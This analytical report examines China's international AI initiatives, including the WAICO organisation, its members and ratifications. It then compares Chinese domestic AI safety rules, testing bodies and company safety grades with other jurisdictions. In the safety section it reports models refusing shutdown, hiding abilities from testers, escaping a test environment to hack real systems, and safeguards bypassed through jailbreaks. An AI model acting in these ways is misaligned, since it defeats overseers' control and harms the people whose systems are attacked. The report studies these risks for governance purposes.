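China's first big success in this area was UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to share knowledge and technology with countries that have less of both. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, a standard that Beijing thinks American chip controls fail to meet.

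A UN resolution can encourage governments to help but can't require them to pay. In July 2026, two years after the Assembly adopted this one, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global. He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, compared with the 140 that had co-sponsored the resolution.

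China and Zambia lead the UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which includes eighty countries and UN entities, according to Basu. A "group of friends" is an informal caucus that governments can join without taking on duties. This one organises seminars and other events that give officials useful contacts and some knowledge, but it can't commit anyone's money.

Outside the UN, China runs its workshops and two cooperation centres, one for Laos and one for BRICS, the latter established in Shanghai in January 2025. Both centres are meant to help partner countries build AI infrastructure and train specialists. Basu considers such help a real opportunity for those countries, but doesn't say how many people have attended, what China has spent or what the trainees did afterwards. Without that information, it is clear that China has set up the centres but not how much they have helped. An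 Ethiopian engineer trained in Shanghai, for example, may return to a ministry that can't afford to run the systems she has learned to build.

### The promises of July 2026

Xi made a more specific offer at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026. Caixin Global reports that over the next five years China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and install "Mazu", its AI system for early weather warnings, in 30 of them. It will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

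Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year. Divided equally, that would be seven or eight people a year from each of roughly 130 developing countries, or about 27 from each of the other 37 WAICO signatories if China kept the places for them. Eight people a year could staff a government AI office in Lesotho fairly quickly, but they would make little difference in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. The length of the courses matters even more than the number of places, and Caixin Global's account doesn't specify whether a "place" means, for example, a two-week seminar or a two-year degree.

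The announcements give no budget for China's training programme, so a partner government can't yet tell whether China plans to spend ten million dollars on it or a billion. The figures in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) are for domestic business. Companies and officials signed agreements at the closing ceremony for 32 AI projects in Shanghai, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion). The lack of an aid figure may not mean much, since the conference is also a trade fair and ministries usually announce aid budgets later.

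The Mazu promise will be the easiest to check, because it is simple to establish whether a national weather service uses the system. The table lists the evidence that would show each offer had made a practical difference.

| Offer | Position in early December 2026 | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS and Laos centres | Set up | Equipment and projects in the partner countries |
| 5,000 training places | Promised by 2031 | Numbers completing courses, and the jobs they do afterwards |
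| Centres with six regional groups | Promised by 2031 | Centres with their own staff and computing power outside China |
| Mazu in 30 countries | Promised by 2031 | Earlier and more accurate warnings than the old system gave |

### Free models, expensive computers

Open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have reached more people than any Chinese government programme. People who run these models on their own computers don't pay the developer for each question. At the first UN Global Dialogue, in July 2026, Beijing presented China's low-cost open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Washington argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. A week later in Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open-source work as valuable for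 the world.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Open weights come close to meeting both conditions. A hospital in Kenya can download a model without depriving a school in Senegal, and the developer can't take the copy back. But somebody has to buy the computers that run the model, and the best open models need a lot of them. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to computing power as well as to advanced models.

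Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The estimate does not show how many African organisations run the weights on their own machines, which would make them independent of the supplier. The Nigerian start-up and the Malaysian assistant NurAI, both built on DeepSeek's models, are better examples of that independence, but two cases are too few to show how common it is.

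Whether Beijing deserves credit for Chinese companies' open-weight models is debatable. Its policy favours open source, but the companies also release weights to win customers and build their reputation abroad, and they could stop once this no longer helps their business. A government can keep using a model it has downloaded, but a model from 2026 will look dated by 2028. Free access to newer models depends on Chinese companies choosing to release them and on Beijing continuing to allow it.

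### What the members of WAICO agreed to

When Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business. Little happened in public for almost a year. In June 2026 the State Council's press office said China was speeding up preparations, which CGTN (2026) described as a response to calls from the Global South to close the digital divide. TNW reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July.

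China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". State media went further, with Xinhua publishing *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Whether WAICO is the first depends on whether one counts the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an older group of governments linked to the OECD, as such an organisation.

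That comparison comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Under the agreement, SESEC says, a Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Observer status could be useful to a government that wants to follow WAICO's work without having to justify membership to the United States.

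Neither SESEC nor the Foreign Ministry says how the Council votes, who pays or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The voting rule will strongly affect who controls the organisation. If each member has one vote and the majority decides, China could be outvoted. If decisions need consensus, China could block any of them, but so could a small member such as Lesotho. Votes could also be weighted by financial contribution, as they partly are at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015. China has more than a quarter of the votes there, so it can block the biggest decisions, which need three-quarters.

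Funding can matter as much as votes. If China paid for nearly everything, members would hesitate to outvote it, even if the rules allowed them to. The Secretariat would be more independent if many members contributed to its budget, though many of these governments have little money to spare.

### Inside the UN's orbit, outside its system

WAICO lists supporting the UN among its priorities, but Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system. The General Assembly therefore has no say over its budget or leadership. Guterres attended the signing and, the next day, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He added that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

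Guterres's presence was very valuable to Beijing, which has always said that the UN should be at the centre, but it did not make WAICO a UN body. WAICO also doesn't yet meet Guterres's own standard of a seat for every nation. The UN's Global Dialogue already does, while about four-fifths of the UN's members have not joined WAICO.

The Dialogue and WAICO could still divide the work sensibly. The Dialogue is a short yearly meeting with no training programme, so a standing organisation with its own staff could do things the Dialogue can't. Problems would arise if WAICO's members began to settle their positions in Shanghai before each Dialogue, and Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO this way.

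### Training, matchmaking and support for the UN

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The organisation will build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. It will also support the UN, mainly by helping to carry out the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

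Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry wants a phone app that recognises crop diseases from photographs. Under the capacity-building priority, WAICO might train two of the ministry's engineers and pay for research with a Zambian university. Its matchmaking platform might then find a company with a suitable model and another with a data centre nearby. If the app raised harvests, the ministry could report it as progress towards the UN's goal on hunger.

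The matchmaking is the most unusual part of the plan, and the part from which China has the most to gain. Most WAICO members are buyers, and China is the only member whose companies can supply everything from chips to chatbots. The app could still be a good purchase if it recognises maize disease for Zambian farmers, and a Chinese company may well offer the best price. The important questions are whether an Indian or American company could offer its product through the same platform, and whether the ministry could see the competing prices.

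It is also unclear whether WAICO will write technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards among WAICO's main functions, along with making systems work together and supporting open source. Standards are not among the three priorities SESEC lists, and Ma's plan to start with technical and ethical guidelines seems to have given way to training and trade. This may only be a difference of emphasis. If WAICO does write standards, Zambia's app could work more easily with its neighbours' systems, but a standard built around Chinese products would also make it more expensive to change supplier later. SESEC considers it an open question whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

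### Little power over AI safety

The agreement includes safety among its aims, and SESEC mentions a commitment to mitigate risks. But for now, WAICO is only a forum for discussing severe AI risks. Nothing in the structure or priorities SESEC describes would let it inspect a laboratory, order a test or stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

WAICO could expand its role without a new treaty, because its Council can set up working groups. In Shanghai, Guterres called for mutually recognised governance standards covering how to test models, how to identify risks and who is liable for harm. China's 2025 Action Plan had already suggested something similar for safety assessments. A shared testing service run by WAICO might catch problems that a ministry in Laos or Togo would miss.

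China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so a serious testing service would spend much of its time on Chinese models. If Beijing let experts from Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya publish their results, even those that embarrassed a Chinese company, it would be doing something few governments with leading AI companies have done. A group that tested only small applications, or let developers report their own results, would contribute much less.

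WAICO has no authority over American laboratories, but its members could influence them as customers by agreeing not to buy any medical or financial model without evidence that it has undergone certain tests. Their combined market is large enough that companies would take notice if the members acted together.

### Who joined

According to SESEC, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed on 16 July, and eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's list counts Russia as part of Asia.

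| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
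| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

According to SESEC, a Chinese research centre estimates that these 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is generous, since they have about two-fifths of the world's people. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Some WAICO members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, have long been hostile to Washington and have few other international AI groups to join. Others, including Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal, hold competitive elections and deal regularly with Western governments. Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union, which requires it to bring its laws into line with EU rules, including those on AI. Serbia would have to choose between WAICO's standards and the EU's if they ever conflicted.

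No G7 or EU member is on the list, and neither are South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Mexico. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have also stayed out, although they belong to BRICS with China. India has a border dispute with China and also wants to speak for developing countries, while the Gulf states are building data centres around American chips. Those are plausible reasons for caution, though each government may have others. Companies can still build on Chinese models when their government has not joined a Chinese organisation, as in Nigeria.

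WAICO has not matched the early support for China's infrastructure bank, whose 57 founding members included Britain, Germany, France and India, despite American objections. Unlike WAICO, the bank offers contracts and a return on capital, and Western governments have become much warier of Chinese technology since 2015. But WAICO also recruited fewer of the governments at the conference than it might have. The Shanghai government counted official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, and about 80 at its high-level meeting on governance. Even allowing for the organisations, which cannot sign as states, many delegations left without joining.

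### Why they joined

Kazakhstan has given the fullest account of what it wants. Caixin Global reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road. He also argued that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from chips to ethics, and saw a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. A regional office would bring Kazakhstan jobs, visitors and some influence over an organisation that its larger neighbours, Russia and China, might otherwise run.

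Cambodia's Hun Manet, who was preparing a national AI strategy and new cybersecurity laws, wanted practical results and didn't want AI to become a geopolitical divide. Russia emphasises inequality between countries. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) presents WAICO as a way to prevent a digital divide that the race to develop AI could make worse. Russia also has a more political motive, since its Foreign Ministry describes AI as another area of cooperation with Beijing.

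Many governments also seem to see WAICO as a matter of technology and economics, judging by whom they sent to sign. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Laos and Pakistan, however, sent their foreign ministers.

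The second group was more modest. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while ambassadors in Beijing signed for five other countries. Vietnam, which has tried to stay on good terms with both China and the United States, signed through its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in for an ambassador. Vietnam may have wanted to join quietly, or the ambassador's post may have been vacant at the time.

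An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with its help on AI, and that it presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race". Seven ASEAN members are on the list.

A government can accept part of the offer without joining China's organisation, as Thailand has done. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul went to Shanghai and called for AI to be used against online fraud and human trafficking, which are serious problems along Thailand's borders. He welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence with other countries. Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, is not among the 37.

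In May 2026, Basu observed that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. That was out of date within two months, but the rest of his assessment has held up better. He also argued that developing countries want to work with China, the EU and the United States at once, and that many see value in human rights safeguards as well as in China's emphasis on public order. The signatories' public statements in Shanghai do not commit them to buying Chinese products or voting with Beijing. A country that wants to work with all three powers can join WAICO and buy American chips as part of the same policy.

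### What has happened since August

A government usually signs an agreement to show that it intends to join, then commits itself later by ratifying or accepting the agreement under its own law. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision Xinhua published that day. Brasil de Fato reports that China was the first country to ratify it.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members, one more than SESEC's list, so another country must have joined after July. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) attributes the same figure to the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said China would now work to get the organisation physically running, with an emphasis on practical cooperation in the Global South.

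Russia was the next to approve the agreement. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government published a decree of acceptance signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin. The Russian Foreign Ministry now has to notify Beijing, as Sputnik also reported. In four and a half months, two of the 38 signatories are known to have approved the agreement.

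This pace is reasonable for a treaty, since many parliaments take a year or more to ratify one, but it isn't especially fast. China's mediation organisation in Hong Kong opened in October 2025, less than five months after its signing ceremony. WAICO is still preparing for full operation after about the same time, and SESEC described WAICO's leadership and internal governance as unsettled.

The first two members to commit to WAICO are both permanent members of the UN Security Council, which is a little unfortunate for an organisation that wants to speak for the Global South. Early ratification by Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya would be stronger evidence that developing countries want WAICO for their own purposes.

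### A service, a bloc or a letterhead

*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's CISS hosted by Xiao Qian, devoted part of an episode to whether Americans see WAICO as "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good". WAICO could easily be both. American aid after the Second World War rebuilt Western Europe and also tied it to the United States, and few Europeans thought those ties made the rebuilding worthless.

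WAICO could be useful because governments want the kind of help it proposes to offer. Cambodia wants computing power, Kazakhstan wants a regional office, and neither has a vote in the G7 or the OECD. WAICO is open to any state, and the priorities in SESEC's summary match what these governments have asked for. However, WAICO has not yet provided any of it, and Xi's promises in July were made on behalf of China, not WAICO. If China could deliver the 5,000 places without WAICO, members may reasonably ask what the organisation adds.

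No Western power belongs to WAICO, and Beijing has an obvious interest in friendly votes at the UN, so critics have some grounds for calling it a bloc. But a bloc has to vote together, and China and Russia, WAICO's two largest military powers, don't always do so. In December 2025 Russia opposed the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. Brazil and Iran would find it even harder to agree on content moderation or surveillance. The first good test will be the UN's next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. The critics would have a much stronger case if WAICO's members arrived with a common text on sovereignty that few of them had previously supported.

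The organisation has a large membership and a serious sponsor, but for now it exists mostly on paper. That could change within a year, and its first budget will be the earliest solid evidence. One per cent of the money that went into the Shanghai deals in July would be about $60 million, a respectable start. China will probably pay most of the early costs, as hosts often do, so its share in the third or fourth year will be more revealing than its share in the first. It will also matter whether the money is spent on conferences or on courses and computing time.

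Staffing the Secretariat will come next. A Chinese head would be unsurprising, but a Secretariat made up largely of officials on loan from Chinese ministries would have trouble telling Beijing anything it didn't want to hear. It would help to recruit openly from many countries and to hire both diplomats and engineers who can test AI models.

The projects will affect people most directly. Outsiders can judge them by who could bid, whether WAICO publishes the results and whether a member that has quarrelled with Beijing still gets its share. If Zambia's ministry chose an Indian model for its crop app and WAICO paid for the training anyway, it would be hard to argue that the organisation exists to sell Chinese technology. If every project came with Chinese servers and a Chinese model, members might still be better off than before, but they would have fewer suppliers to turn to when the contract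 ended.

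## Do China's safety rules at home match its statements abroad?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent loss of control over AI. China can build all of these at home without any other country's agreement, so its domestic rules are good evidence of how serious its leaders are about this. So far, the binding rules mostly govern what AI systems present to the public. Severe AI risks appear mainly in official guidance, which has grown more detailed every year since 2024 but can legally be ignored by companies.

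### What companies must do

Chinese AI policy has several layers, ranging from binding regulations to voluntary measures, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China* (2024). China has separate rules rather than a general AI law. Most of these rules cover one kind of product, and many come from the CAC, the internet regulator.

| Rule | Date | Main duties | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; promote "mainstream" values; let users turn off personalised feeds | Political content; unfair treatment of users and workers |
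| Deepfakes | In force January 2023 | Label synthetic media; check users' identities | Fraud and disinformation |
| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Respect "core socialist values"; protect personal data; pass an assessment before launch | Political content; discrimination; privacy |
| Content labelling | In force September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content | Deception |
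| AI ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Have a committee review projects before they start | Research risks in general |
| Human-like AI companions | Issued April 2026 | Keep AI partners away from minors | Emotional dependence |

None of these measures mainly targets severe AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group critical of Beijing, also describes the political and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive (HRIC, 2026), and the text of the rules supports that description.

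China's closest equivalent to a licence for AI models is a filing system. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it has to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. TC260, a technical standards committee that works under the CAC, published the standard for these assessments in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Companies must test a model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. TC260 also told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but set no test for any of these.

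Companies also don't have to file systems that they don't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model and use it only for its own research without filing it. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a similar Chinese agent could do the same damage before the CAC had any reason to look at it.

The ethics rules come closer to addressing severe risks because they apply before a project begins. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a brief from Concordia AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up review committees or send projects to an outside service centre for review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A careful committee could stop a reckless experiment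 with self-copying agents, but a company's own committee would be judging its employer's project, which could be worth a lot of money.

China has not filled the gap by changing its main laws either. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* describes them as part of a trend towards more active governance of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes them as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that one of the scholars' drafts of a full AI law, from Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would protect whistleblowers. This could be very useful because employees are often the first to see a worrying test result, but the draft has no legal force.

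### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The guidance is much closer to what Chinese leaders say abroad. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It wrote version 1.0 to put Xi's 2023 Initiative into practice, according to the introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). That version focused on risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use.

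Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. TC260 warned that terrorists and extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To guard against loss of control, it wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee recognised that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones, but proposed only that developers do more to assess how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this response unsatisfying.

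Sheehan and Singer also judge that the framework's main audience was Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, not foreigners. TC260 did publish an English translation and call for some international cooperation, but it released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If they are right, the concern about severe risks is not just meant to impress diplomats.

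TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again during Cybersecurity Week, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its warnings are the strongest of the three versions. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could escape human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. One of the framework's principles repeats Xi's list from July. The committee also brings some of China's diplomacy into the framework by counting export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software.

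Beijing sounded far calmer abroad that month. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). A government can worry about losing control of AI and still distrust an American company's plan to slow its development. But anyone who read only the ministry's statements would underestimate how much Chinese officials have written about the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers.

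Chinese experts don't all treat loss of control as urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that the most advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority.

All three versions are guidance. On state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it is not compulsory (interview in 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). TC260 can also turn guidance into standards fairly quickly. Four months after version 1.0, it had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement that version, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Standards on labelling AI-generated content, which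 are among the easiest to write, had taken effect by October 2025. Measuring whether a model might evade its operators is technically harder for every country.

Officials admit that practice is behind. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said in September 2026 that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still urgently needed (央广网, China's state radio, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

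### Who tests the models

China has no single government body like Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the American CAISI. Their usual counterpart in international discussions is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits a group of leading scholars with creating the association. Its members, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do their own research and testing.

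The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose founding dean is Zeng Yi, does more technical work. It maintains ForesightSafety Bench, a public set of safety tests for AI models. Its short name resembles that of Britain's UK AISI, but UK AISI is part of a government department and had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Some companies let it test their models before release. Neither institute can block a release.

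The CAC can keep a service off the Chinese market, but it lacks the specialised staff to evaluate frontier models. Version 3.0 suggests getting round this by having companies test their own models, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks, according to Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the document. This could work well if the third parties were free to report bad results for large Chinese companies.

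### Company promises and outside grades

Chinese companies have made several rounds of voluntary promises. China Daily reports that seventeen of them signed safety commitments coordinated through the AI Industry Alliance of China. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a slightly expanded version, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

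Developers that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a framework explaining which severe risks they would test for and what they would do if a model became too dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no such framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale from A+ to F.

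| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI (US) | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

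The three Chinese companies are well behind the three American leaders, but two of them did better than xAI, and Mistral came last. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also did better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes privacy and safety benchmark scores. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities.

This is roughly what one would expect from China's rules, since the companies appear to do what the law requires and it requires little on severe risks. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation at home rather than their own initiative, and they described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

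The index partly measures how much companies publish, so it may underrate work that Chinese developers do not publish. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers were also unhappy with the leaders, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, along with the laboratory's own test results, and updated the framework in July 2026. Any of the three Chinese companies could adopt it, so lack of knowledge is not what holds them back.

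### What tests of Chinese models found

In July 2026 *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported a UK AISI finding that people could get past DeepSeek's guardrails on cybersecurity by asking again. A year earlier, CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model using a common technique for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI works for a rival government, but the Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

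Weak safeguards matter more as the models improve. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, about six months behind the best American models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which tracks such risks across leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stalled. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

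Moonshot has since made the clearest sacrifice for safety by a Chinese company. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro still made about five-sixths of the gain it would have made without the removal.

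Leaving material out of training makes particular sense for open-weight models. Skilled users can often remove a model's refusals, but teaching it the missing material takes more work. They can still try, and a model that is very good at programming will gain much hacking ability even without that material. TC260 had recommended the same method for data on weapons of mass destruction. The filing rules set no limit on a model's hacking ability, so Moonshot probably made the choice itself, perhaps with some official encouragement.

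Z.ai has also become more careful, releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. In October, researchers still got the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

China's caution may have motives other than safety. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, connects tighter rules and slower releases to a long contest over whose technology developing countries will use. One contributor to DigiChina's forum could not tell whether possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open models came from worry about AI safety or about losing valuable know-how. China introduced export controls on AI in the autumn, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. A company's motive for weakening its model's hacking skills makes little difference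 to people at a hospital under attack, but it matters more for predicting whether Moonshot will do the same when its next model faces stronger competition.

### A Chinese-led comparison of 24 countries

In November 2026 a group of mainly Chinese researchers published a broader comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led it, as they had the previous year's report. The writers came from Beijing-AISI, two Chinese universities and the Conference itself. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, as did the British Standards Institution and other foreign organisations.

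The researchers looked for public evidence to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a regulator had actually suspended or restricted an AI system. They then rated each country on 22 indicators, using five tiers from S (the highest) to D. Certain key conditions decide the tier, so a country can't reach the top by meeting many minor ones. To get an S for safety testing, for example, a country needs published results from attempts to make specific models misbehave, tests of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessing models before release. EU law counts toward the ratings of France, Germany and Italy.

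The table gives the share of countries in the top two tiers, which the researchers describe as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
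| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on how AI is deployed | About a fifth |

Most governments are better at writing standards than at checking or controlling AI systems, and the same can fairly be said of China. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China. The researchers chose not to give overall scores or rankings, so the study does not show whether China or the United States governs AI better.

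The method gives more weight to whether a rule exists than to its content. Rules from a single department qualify as AI legislation, which helps countries that regulate this way, as China does. A filing system can qualify as a control on deployment even if the assessment is mostly about political content. One question is whether a country has a national AI safety institute "or equivalent specialist body", so researchers from Beijing-AISI had to decide how to classify institutions like their own. The study still has value because its criteria are public, and anyone who disagrees can reapply them with stricter definitions.

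### The same questions for Washington and Brussels

| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there binding rules for general-purpose models? | Yes, for services to the public, but no general AI law | No general federal law; some state laws | Yes, under the AI Act, since August 2025 |
| What happens before release? | Assessment and filing, mostly about content | Voluntary federal testing, mostly about cyber risks | Developers of the most powerful models must assess severe risks |
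| Who can test models for the government? | Several agencies with little frontier expertise | CAISI, with no power to block a release | The Commission's AI Office |
| Which company has the best safety grade? | Z.ai, D- | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F (the only one graded) |

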